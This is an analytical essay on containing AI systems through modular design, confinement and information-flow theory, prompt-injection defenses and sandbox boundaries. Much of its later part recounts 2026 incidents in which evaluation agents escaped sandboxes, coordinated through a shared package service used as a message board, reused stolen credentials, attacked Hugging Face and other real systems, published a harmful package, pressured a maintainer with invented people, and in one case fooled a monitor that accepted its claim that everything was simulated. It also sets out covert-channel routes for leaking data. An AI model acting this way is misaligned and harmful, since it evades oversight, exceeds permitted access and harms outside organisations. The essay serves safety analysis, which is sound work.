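There is less evidence about tasks that need several modules. Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules together without worsening predictions about virology, although they had never trained the model that way. But they tested one domain at a time, so they showed that the modules don't disturb each other but didn't test whether they can work together. Even the lack of disturbance took some training. When the core had never run with a module during training on general stories, it scored 0.98 alone and 0.87 with a module switched on. When it had always run with one, it scored only 0.79 alone, because it had come to depend on the modules. Settings in between gave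 about 0.93 both with and without a module.

EMO's results also suggest a limit. On the exams' miscellaneous questions, which don't belong to one subject, its small subsets did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did worse than the subset alone, so the other experts must have interfered with some of what the subset had learned.

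### An experiment at frontier scale

A developer could settle the question by training pairs of models at increasing sizes, up to the frontier, with the same data and computing power for both models in a pair. One would be a standard model, and the other would have removable modules around a shared core. Both would then go through the same further training, including reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools. At sizes where a third model is affordable, the developer would also train one without the texts for one of the modules, as a benchmark for complete removal.

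The first result to check is how much extra computing power the modular model needs to match the standard one. If the extra amount stays at a few percent or falls as models grow, integration is mostly an accident of training. If it rises steadily, large models need integration more than small ones do.

The tests should include tasks that combine subjects, such as judging a chemistry patent, which takes both chemistry and law. A modular model could match the standard one on each subject separately but fail on these tasks, and the critics would then be right about combined tasks.

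To test containment, the developer would delete a module and fine-tune the remaining model on increasing amounts of text, measured as a share of the text the module originally learned from. The removal is complete if the knowledge returns no faster than in the model that never had it. The developer should repeat the test after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which was enough to restore much of the hazardous biology knowledge in Qwen3.5. The developer would also make small changes to one module's activity, before and after the further training, to measure how strongly the modules affect each other and whether that effect has grown.

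## The view that boundaries can contain AI agents

People who run AI agents need to contain them before anyone trains a frontier model with removable parts, and many think they can. They leave the network as it is and control what the agent can read, which tools it can use and what can leave its sandbox. The deployment as a whole could then be nearly decomposable even if the network's functions are thoroughly mixed.

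Proponents mainly argue that a boundary can be far simpler than what it encloses. A program that forwards only "yes" or "no" may have a few dozen lines of code. Engineers can specify exactly what it should do, test it and let outsiders audit it, but nobody can do the same for a model's hundreds of billions of weights. The limit on what the agent can send also doesn't depend on the model, since a much cleverer agent can still send only one "yes" or "no" per question.

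In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, observed that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however obscure its internal code is. If an agent never receives customer records, for example, no other component can get them from that agent. Drexler conceded that a system can infer some things that nobody gave it. His point therefore applies best to passwords, customer records and other facts specific to a deployment, and least well to general knowledge, which a language model already has from training.

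### The confinement problem

The theory of such boundaries is older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program and has to give it confidential data. If the program does its job badly, the customer will see the wrong results and can complain, but if it secretly passes the data to its owner, there will usually be no sign of it. Preventing this is the confinement problem. Lampson wanted a solution for any program, including a hostile one, so it couldn't depend on understanding how the program works. His analysis therefore also applies to neural networks.

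Lampson listed the ways such a program could leak data. It could keep the data until its owner next used it, write them to a file, or encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It could also use file locks, which stop one program from opening a file while another is using it. The program opens a file to signal 1 and closes it to signal 0, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file. Or it could alternate between heavy computing and reading from disk, which would change the computer's speed in a pattern that the owner's program could read as a message.

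Lampson called this last route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information. Even with noise, a suitable code can send a message reliably through any effect on the computer's speed, however small. An AI agent has many channels of this kind, such as the order in which it opens two permitted web pages or how long it takes to reply.

Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then confine it, but he considered this "quite impractical" because even reading from disk involves the operating system. He therefore allowed it to call programs that the customer trusts or that are also confined. He proposed that the customer decide what goes into the bill and the covert channels. For example, the customer fixes the bill in advance, and the operating system makes the program run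 at a set pace.

This can make the program much slower, so for customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson mentioned the less demanding option of limiting how much a covert channel can carry. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner (1975) similarly concluded that closing the other channels adds little overhead, while closing covert channels slows the system unreasonably.

### Exact separation

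Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what it would mean for a boundary to let nothing through. Take any sequence of commands w that a group of users G and other people give to a computer. Write out(w, u) for what another user, u, sees afterwards, and purge(w) for the same sequence without the commands from G. The group does not interfere with u if, for every possible sequence,

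out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u)

If G is an AI agent, noninterference means that u sees exactly what u would have seen if the agent had never done anything. According to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, noninterference gave a formal basis to military systems that handle several levels of secrecy.

In Simon's terms, noninterference means that the coupling is exactly zero in one direction. The user may still affect the agent. A wall between two rooms can't limit influence to one direction like this, because heat can cross it either way.

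Goguen and Meseguer separated the policy, which lists what must not affect what, from the description of the system. Engineers can then prove that the system as described satisfies the policy. But the proof covers only what the description includes. If the description leaves out reply times, an agent could still send information by varying them.

Useful systems can rarely meet this standard. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives two examples: an election has to publish a total that depends on secret votes, and a password checker that rejects a wrong guess reveals that the guess is not the password. An agent that satisfied noninterference towards its user could never give that user an answer. Operators who want any benefit from a sandbox must therefore let some information out, so they can achieve near separation at most.

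### Counting what gets through

Quantitative information flow, the theory Smith discusses, measures how much a system reveals about a secret. The leak is the uncertainty about the secret before someone sees the output minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the secret is a random 32-bit number and the program prints its last 5 bits, 5 bits have leaked and 27 remain unknown.

The average leak depends on how likely each secret is. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) uses the example of one guess at a random 64-bit password. The guess is almost certainly wrong, so the answer reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. If "right" and "wrong" were equally likely, it would reveal a whole bit. That is the channel's capacity, the most it can carry under any circumstances. For an output with N distinguishable values, the capacity is

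C = log₂ N

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so ten thousand of them carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. That is about 200 words of English in an ordinary text file, or perhaps eight times as many with excellent compression. Capacity is a useful measure because, as Alvim (2014) explains, if it is small, the leak is small whatever the receiver knew beforehand.

The bound counts everything the receiver can distinguish, including things the designer didn't think of as part of the answer:

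| What the receiver can distinguish in each reply | Bits per reply | Bytes in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1,250 |
| Yes, no or silence | 1.58 | 1,981 |
| Yes or no, arriving at any of 1,000 moments | 10.97 | 13,707 |
| 100 characters of free text | 657 | 821,000 |

In the third row, the timing carries about ten times as much information as the answers. An operator can remove the timing information by holding every reply until a fixed time, which is Lampson's rule about running at a set pace. In the last row, the agent can write anything, and the boundary hardly limits it.

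Whether 1,250 bytes is a small leak depends on what the operator wants to protect. That is enough space for 39 cryptographic keys of 256 bits each, but copying a model with 100 billion one-byte weights would take 80 million batches of 10,000 answers. The same boundary could therefore stop an agent from stealing its own weights without protecting a key.

Even a correctly calculated average leak can be misleading. Smith compares two programs that handle a random secret, for example one 64 bits long. The first prints the whole secret if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. The first is less safe, because it reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while someone who sees the second program's output has one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing the rest. Yet the first has the lower average leak, about 8.2 bits compared with 9. Ranking them by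 capacity gives the right order, with about 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second.

A channel's capacity measures how much information it can carry, not how much harm that information can do. A single bit can do great harm if an agent's "yes" is enough to release a payment or install new software on a million computers. A narrow channel limits what an agent can reveal, but the operator also has to restrict what happens after each answer to limit what the agent can cause.

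### Separate AI services

Drexler's report applied boundaries to the whole of AI development. It proposed comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that each do a limited task, such as translating or designing a circuit. One of these services would develop new services. Many people expected the most advanced AI to be a single agent that improved itself and pursued goals in the world. Together, the services could do everything that agent could, but the connections between them would be visible, and people could restrict and monitor them.

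Drexler suggested several controls that don't require anyone to understand how the systems work. Developers can limit what information a system receives, reset it between jobs so that it doesn't retain what it learned, and train it for only one task. They can also monitor which other services it calls. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request for help making neurotoxins might set off a warning.

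He didn't think this solved the problem of controlling a dangerous agent. He saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and expected that someone would use the services to build such an agent unless others prevented it. He also thought the familiar picture of one powerful AI in a box with only humans outside was unrealistic. He argued that most of the world's AI capacity would be outside any one box, so people could use other AI systems to help control the one inside.

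Drexler published the report just before large language models became important, and critics have since objected that it missed them. One general model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, so the services may be separate only in name. This weakens his point about missing information, because the model behind a translation service may contain a good deal of virology. Defenders reply that developers still adapt general models to narrow roles, and that memory and communication between copies remain optional. The reply is reasonable, but it changes where the boundary lies. Operators of a translation service can't rely on the model lacking information, so they have to restrict the requests it gets, the tools it can use and the form of its output. Services that share a model may also fail together.

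Interest in separate services has continued nonetheless. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite Drexler as a precedent for their view that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, one agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends and a fourth writes the financial report. They think such a network may be easier to govern than a single system, because people can regulate the transactions between agents even if they can't read the agents' internal processing. But they warn that the network may acquire abilities that tests of individual agents won't reveal.

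### Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

Boundaries also have to control what comes in. An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in them, which is known as prompt injection. The model receives its user's request and the attacker's text as the same kind of input, so training it to ignore the attacker works only some of the time.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the programmer Simon Willison's alternative, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and returns values, such as a date or an address, but can't use tools.

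CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses a layer of ordinary software to enforce this division. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the client named in the meeting notes. The privileged model uses only the request to write a short program that opens the notes, has the quarantined model extract the client's address, and sends the report there. The software records where each value came from and, before sending anything, checks whether a value from that source may be used for that purpose. An attacker who has edited the notes can't add a step to the program, and if they change the address, the check can block the email. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for prompt injection, and did about as well on the tasks as other agents.

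*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL works even for companies that have no access to a model's internals. It also compares CaMeL with a sandbox alone. A sandbox that allows email checks only whether email is permitted, so an injected instruction can make an agent send confidential data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL checks each message and the origin of its contents.

But tracking the origin of data has gaps. Suppose a program sends a harmless message only if a secret bit is 1. The message doesn't contain the secret, but whoever receives it learns the bit. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that FIDES, a similar system, deliberately does not track secrets through this route. FIDES can also be set to let yes-or-no values and choices from short lists pass its checks, on the grounds that their influence is limited, although its developers left this option off in their evaluation.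 This reasoning has the same weakness as in the example of the 10,000 answers. An attacker who controls one yes-or-no value can only choose between two steps that the trusted planner wrote, but one of those steps may be to pay an invoice.

Lampson's first rule forbids memory, but people want assistants that remember earlier conversations. With memory, an instruction hidden in an email could take effect days later. *SPA* (2026) deals with this by labeling everything the agent saves with who may see it and how far to trust it. The labels remain attached in later conversations, so the planner can use a saved item without reading its contents.

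Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, asks what such designs can guarantee. Noninterference is too strict for a useful agent, which has to let web pages and emails affect what it does. Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the imaginary one.

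One rule meets this standard. When the agent first reads anything untrusted, it permanently loses every tool that an injected instruction could misuse. Dongol has a computer-checked proof that the rule works for every plan, provided that each injection causes only a single tool call and that the model's obedience follows a schedule fixed in advance. A real attacker might break these conditions, for example by writing text that triggers several calls in a row. The rule also blocks useful work. An agent could no longer read a page of train times and then buy the ticket, so it would have to ask its user to buy it or pass the job to another agent through a narrow channel.

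### Agent economies with adjustable boundaries

The largest proposal of this kind concerns whole markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside and outside can affect each other. In a fully permeable sandbox, the agents take part in the human economy, while a completely sealed one would be useless. Tomašev and colleagues think that a large and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident unless people design something else.

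People who hold this view worry about crises that spread faster than people can react. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. One way to contain such a crash is to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold currency worth a billion dollars and can exchange at most ten million dollars' worth a day. A crash that lasts an hour can then take at most ten million dollars out through the exchange. Like the wall between two rooms, the limit only delays the flow, but the delay gives people time to close the exchange. The limit doesn't protect outsiders who own the agents' currency, because the currency loses value at once.

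*Distributional AGI Safety* gives a more detailed design. The operators define, monitor and control every channel into or out of the market, and each agent has its own sandbox. The market is divided into smaller markets with barriers between them. For instance, an agent that runs code can call one with access to data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity rises suspiciously fast. This design is much like Simon's building, except that the operators can change the insulation. Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one of these measures to be enough, and the combination is robust only if the measures mostly fail for different reasons.

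Tomašev and colleagues haven't built such a market, so no one has measured how permeable it would be. No single operator would control its permeability, either. If one company keeps its agents behind a strict gateway but its competitors connect theirs directly to banks and shops, the economy as a whole remains permeable. They therefore describe permeability as a collective action problem.

### The pressure to add connections

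The standing objection to all these designs is that operators won't keep the boundaries narrow. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. An agent is valuable because it can affect the real world, and every channel it uses to do so is also a possible way out. Each new connection brings an immediate benefit, while its risk is uncertain and may fall on someone else. Safety checks also take time and computing power, so careful operators may lose business to careless ones.

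The number of possible leaks also grows faster than the number of connections. An agent that can read from five places and write to four has 20 routes for leaking information, and letting it read from a sixth place adds four more. Access to private email and permission to post on a website may each be safe alone, but together they let an agent publish the email.

Defenders of boundaries reply that each connection can be narrow and logged. Narrowing connections is a strong defense where it is possible, because the capacities of separate channels only add up. If each of the 20 routes carried only 10,000 yes-or-no answers a day, the total would be at most 25,000 bytes a day. But uploading a single one-megabyte file sends 40 times as much. Agents that write software or answer letters need wide channels, so their operators have to rely on checking the content and restricting what the agents can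 read.

Logs are most useful for actions that leave visible results and can be reversed, such as a mistaken payment. They help less with leaks, because the log entry for a covert message looks like any other entry and nobody can take back a leaked secret. There may also be too many entries for people to review. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request can check 960 in an eight-hour day, so a system that makes 100,000 requests a day would need more than a hundred reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers.

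Operators could resist the pressure to add connections by setting a budget for the whole deployment that limits how much information may leave each day and which actions an agent may take without approval. Any new connection would have to fit within the budget or replace an old one, so its effect on the budget would be clear when someone asked for it. But a budget covers only the channels that the operators know about. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and in 2026 agents did get out of their test environments.

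## The view that deployed AI is coupled through what it shares

Agents in two sandboxes can affect each other without escaping if both sandboxes depend on the same outside component. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, supplied two useful terms for this kind of risk in *Normal Accidents* (1984). A system has interactive complexity if failures in different parts can combine in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if its parts have so little slack between them that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are.

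Perrow traced much interactive complexity to components that serve several others at once, which Simon had treated as an exception in his account of the economy. Perrow's tight coupling depends on time as well as strength. In the two-room case, the temperatures converge with a time constant of 100 minutes, so the rooms are loosely coupled for a caretaker who checks them every ten minutes but tightly coupled for one who comes once a day.

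On this view, many AI workloads that are nominally separate are in fact connected. Each agent may have its own sandbox, but the agents often install software from the same service, log in with the same credentials and save files in the same storage. A service that every run can read from and write to connects them all. It can even connect runs that never exist at the same time, because a later run can read files that an earlier one left there.

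### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case is an incident that OpenAI described in an August 2026 technical report. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release. Each run had its own sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant agents with different tasks to work alone.

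The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service, which stored packages and could fetch new ones from the internet. Many runs logged in to it with the same credential. The sandboxes separated the runs from one another, but each run was linked to this service, which was linked to the internet.

The trouble began during training, two months before the attack on another company. On May 8, an agent needed documents from the internet that it couldn't reach. It tried to get them through the package service, failed, and accidentally left a file there. (OpenAI's list of key events also includes an earlier file, from April 20.) On May 12, another agent lacked a file for its task and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, more agents began to find such notes and write their own, and the service gradually became a message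 board. The shared credential gave them enough access to do this without a security flaw.

By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the package service, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed both the board and the forbidden internet access around that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

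Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, discovered that someone had gained administrator access, and rebuilt it without the shared credential. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the rebuild also erased the message board, although the responders didn't yet understand the board's importance. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and they had a new board by that afternoon. Removing the shared credential had not separated the runs, because they still shared the service.

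Agents then looked for solutions to their tasks at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 10, one of them found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in later evaluations could get them. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox* reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13.

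Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's decisive alert came on July 19, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity around the package service's accounts. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack.

### Which parts were joined, and for how long

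The agents used several links, each through a different shared component. Each period in this table runs from a link's first known use to the day OpenAI cut it or the agents last used it.

| Shared component | What it joined | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Package service before the rebuild | Separate runs with each other | May 12 to July 5 (54 days) |
| The same service's internet connection | Runs with the outside world | May 26 to July 5 (40 days) |
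| Rebuilt package service | Runs with each other and the outside world | July 8 to July 20 (12 days) |
| User credentials in a public dataset | Runs with Hugging Face | July 10 to July 13 (3 days) |
| Keys that agents had left in storage | Earlier runs with a run of a different model | July 13 to July 19 (6 days) |

The last row is the clearest case of coupling through memory. On July 19, agents based on another unreleased model found keys left over from the earlier attacks and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. They didn't have to repeat the work that had produced the keys, or run at the same time as the agents that did it.

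The research model's weights also linked the agents. OpenAI had trained the model while the first message board and the first route to the internet were open. Its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for improvised communication. Rebuilding the package service erased the notes but not the behavior that training had reinforced, which probably helps explain why the agents had a new board within days. OpenAI closed this link on July 25, when it stopped all training and use of the model.

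Sharing matters most when an attack needs several discoveries. Suppose that reaching a target takes four, and that a run has a 10 percent chance of making each one. A single run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making all four, and the chance that at least one of 100 isolated runs does so is about 1 percent. If the 100 runs share a board, each discovery has to happen only once, and the chance that the board ends up with all four is above 99.9 percent. Real discoveries are not independent, and some are useless to other runs, so the real effect is smaller than in this example. The example still explains how the agents could get much further together than anyone would have predicted from tests of single agents.

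Agents also spread mistakes through the board. OpenAI reports that most of the agents had already worked out the secret string for their task from public code. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the string alone wouldn't earn a passing grade. They posted this on the board, and many agents went on attacking Hugging Face to find the intended solution. OpenAI's version of the test only checked the string, so the extra attacks didn't raise the agents' scores. In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A designer who treats a shared service only as a route for stolen data would miss this kind of influence.

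### Who used the message board

Some runs used the links more than others. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Agents that could work longer were also more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the board. How long they could work depended on their reasoning effort, the amount of text a model may generate while it works on a problem. OpenAI had given some agents far more than its commercial products allow, to measure the most its models could do.

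Agents with easy tasks could also use the package service, but they had little reason to misuse it. An engineer who tested the isolation with short, solvable tasks would probably have found the runs almost independent. A measurement of coupling between agents therefore applies only to the kind of task and amount of effort tested.

Perrow's term "interactive complexity" describes this incident better than his term "tight coupling". The incident was interactively complex because the package service did its job and also did something nobody had designed it for, and staff who saw the message board in May and June didn't grasp what it meant. The system was not tightly coupled at first. The decisive alert came 68 days after the first note, and during most of that time OpenAI could have removed the board without much urgency. Coupling became tight only in July, when agents went from running code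 on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. More slack would not have helped unless someone had recognised the earlier signs.

### Open connections in other tests

Nine days after OpenAI announced its agents' involvement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the results of a similar search. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The test environments came from Irregular, a contractor that tests models for AI developers. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

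In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The coupling in these incidents went through public services rather than anything like OpenAI's message board, and Claude never coordinated with other agents. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software. In the hour or so it was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malicious code. Claude had not known the company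 existed, but it used credentials from the scanner to get into the company's other systems. Because so many organisations install packages from PyPI automatically, permission to publish there gives an agent some influence over all of them.

The companies also shared a contractor, Irregular. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular had "unintentionally" provided internet access, and that the models involved came from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Irregular's mistake was a common cause, a single factor that makes several modules fail together even though they don't interact. Irregular did not carry anything from one company's tests into the other's.

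The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents did not break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

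The incidents were not spread evenly over the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Ten runs out of 122 is 8 percent. If the runs were independent, the usual formula would put the true rate between about 4.5 and 14 percent, but they were linked through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One agent left public messages there offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and instructions for using them, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one line of activity that a single agent had started. The sandboxes were separate, but GitHub connected the runs much as the package service had connected OpenAI's. This coupling makes the result harder to interpret, because 10 linked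 runs give less information about the true rate than 10 independent ones would.

### The case for better boundaries

People who trust boundaries reply that the boundaries in these environments were bad. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face attack more of a containment story than an attacker story, and argued that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. He drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic likewise believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

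The testers had also switched off the filters that customers' agents normally have to detect and block dangerous requests, in order to measure the models' full ability to attack. OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in its programming product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

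This reply is convincing for the tests at Anthropic and AISI, where agents used connections that people had left open. It is less convincing for OpenAI, whose agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and had a new way out within two days of the rebuild. But the first message board did not depend on such a flaw. Ordinary precautions, namely separate credentials for each run and a package service that runs could read from but not write to, would have prevented it in its original form.

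Better boundaries may not be enough for long. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but warns that this may change as models become stronger. It also considers some internet access essential for realistic tests, since real attackers have it. Anthropic has partly withdrawn its first explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The attacks required an open connection, but they also depended on how the model behaved.

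A set of boundaries can also fail even when some of them work as designed. Agents in the OpenAI incident took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a company that rents out computing power, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal stated that its platform and isolation had not been compromised. The customer's program was open to anyone on the internet, so the agents could use it without harming Modal's other customers. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on using AI agents, draws attention to the path formed by exposed credentials, ordinary third-party services and other tools, which no single company could see from end to end. Companies that use agents commercially depend on the same kinds of services.

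Faults in boundaries also occur in ordinary commercial products. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports two flaws in the network sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming agent. One would have let an attacker send anything inside the sandbox, including passwords and source code, to any server on the internet. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found both flaws and reported them to Anthropic, which has since fixed them. The flaws are not evidence that anyone lost data or that agents would have used them on their own.

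### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI's first changes dealt with what the runs had shared. The company removed the package service from its research sandboxes and began to isolate, restrict or replace the other services agents could reach. It also required two separate layers of network controls, one around each sandbox and one around the whole computer cluster.

Another leak followed within weeks, on September 20, when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses, another service that many programs share. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that OpenAI's monitoring detected the leak within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the agent kept running for 2.5 hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1.

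In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had used its strongest models to attack its own new boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate across isolated tasks. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for such routes before it resumed training. But the models still found links between tasks after engineers had spent weeks trying to separate them, which supports Lampson's doubts about finding every channel.

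OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the resulting system. It distinguishes three stages in a model's life: research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public. The fullest press account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in Japanese. During research, OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. A sandbox limits what a model can use, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically and calls the security staff.

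OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The shutdown acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop function into an experiment. In Perrow's terms, this makes the system less tightly coupled, because people have more time to act between one failure and the next. The Hugging Face attackers took about one action every 25 seconds. At that pace, agents could take about 360 actions in 2.5 hours but only one or two in 35 seconds. Detection would then be the slower step, since agents could take about 36 actions in the 15 minutes it requires.

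The shutdown system is a shared component, because all research on frontier models depends on it. Perrow warned that safety devices can make a system more complex and cause new accidents. OpenAI has chosen the safer way for this one to fail, since, according to 日本時事新聞, the models' output also stops if the shutdown system becomes unavailable. An attack on it could therefore interrupt all this research at once, which would be expensive, but it shouldn't leave the models running without control.

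When OpenAI's staff start to use a new model, the company restores many of the connections it cut during research. The model can then reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, OpenAI's source code and its internal systems. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, so it tests the model's behaviour beforehand, monitors everything the model does, and uses filters against misuse. A model in research is now much closer to Simon's weakly linked module, but a model that staff are using has strong links to systems the whole company uses. Containment then depends less on isolating the model and more on how it behaves and how quickly people notice when it misbehaves.

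### From test environments to ordinary use

Ordinary deployments are likely to become connected in the same way as the runs. The agents in those runs communicated through a package service and a code-sharing site, and many companies give their agents access to both. An office assistant may also share calendars, inboxes, documents and databases with other agents, and it needs permission to change them. A company can't remove these shared components without losing much of what it pays for. If one agent puts a wrong figure or a harmful instruction in a shared document, other agents may act on it, even if every sandbox works perfectly.

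The rates from these tests don't apply to ordinary use, because most people ask agents to book travel or repair a program, not to attack a computer, and few of their tasks are both impossible and open to unlimited effort. Commercial products also have the safeguards that the testers removed. These differences should make serious incidents much rarer, but nobody has measured how much rarer across ordinary tasks. OpenAI's factor of more than 100 comes from a test in which agents were still trying to attack software. Even if a safeguard made incidents 100 times rarer, a 100-fold increase in runs would leave the expected number of incidents unchanged.

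The lack of similar reports from ordinary companies is weak evidence that their agents are well separated. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI keep detailed records of what their agents do, and they had reasons to search those records. The organisations that agents attacked often didn't notice. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the intrusion. An ordinary company that doesn't keep its agents' transcripts would have little chance of finding a message board like the one at OpenAI.

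Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts is better evidence that serious incidents are rare, but it covered Anthropic's internal work, not its customers' use of Claude. Its first pass searched for signs of internet access, which agents that influenced each other only through internal files might not have shown. Automated reviewers can also make mistakes that depend on the model under review. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning, a component the two shared, and accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

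A company could measure this coupling in its own systems instead of estimating it from other people's accidents. It could place a harmless marker, such as a distinctive sentence, in the files that one agent is allowed to change, then search the records of all its other agents for it. The share of agents that pick up the marker, and the time this takes, would show how strongly the shared components couple them. The company should repeat the test with impossible tasks and plenty of time, because agents at OpenAI used their message board mainly for problems they couldn't solve.

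## Whether a weak link stays weak

The two views of containment first differ on how much safety a narrow boundary provides. Simon's theorem covers quantities that even out, such as heat. With these, a link a thousand times weaker takes a thousand times longer to matter, so an operator who keeps improving the insulation can delay the effect for almost any length of time. But a weak link can matter much sooner in AI systems, because agents can copy a leaked instruction or look for gaps in the boundary, and a model can keep habits it learned while a leak was open.

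### Leaks that multiply

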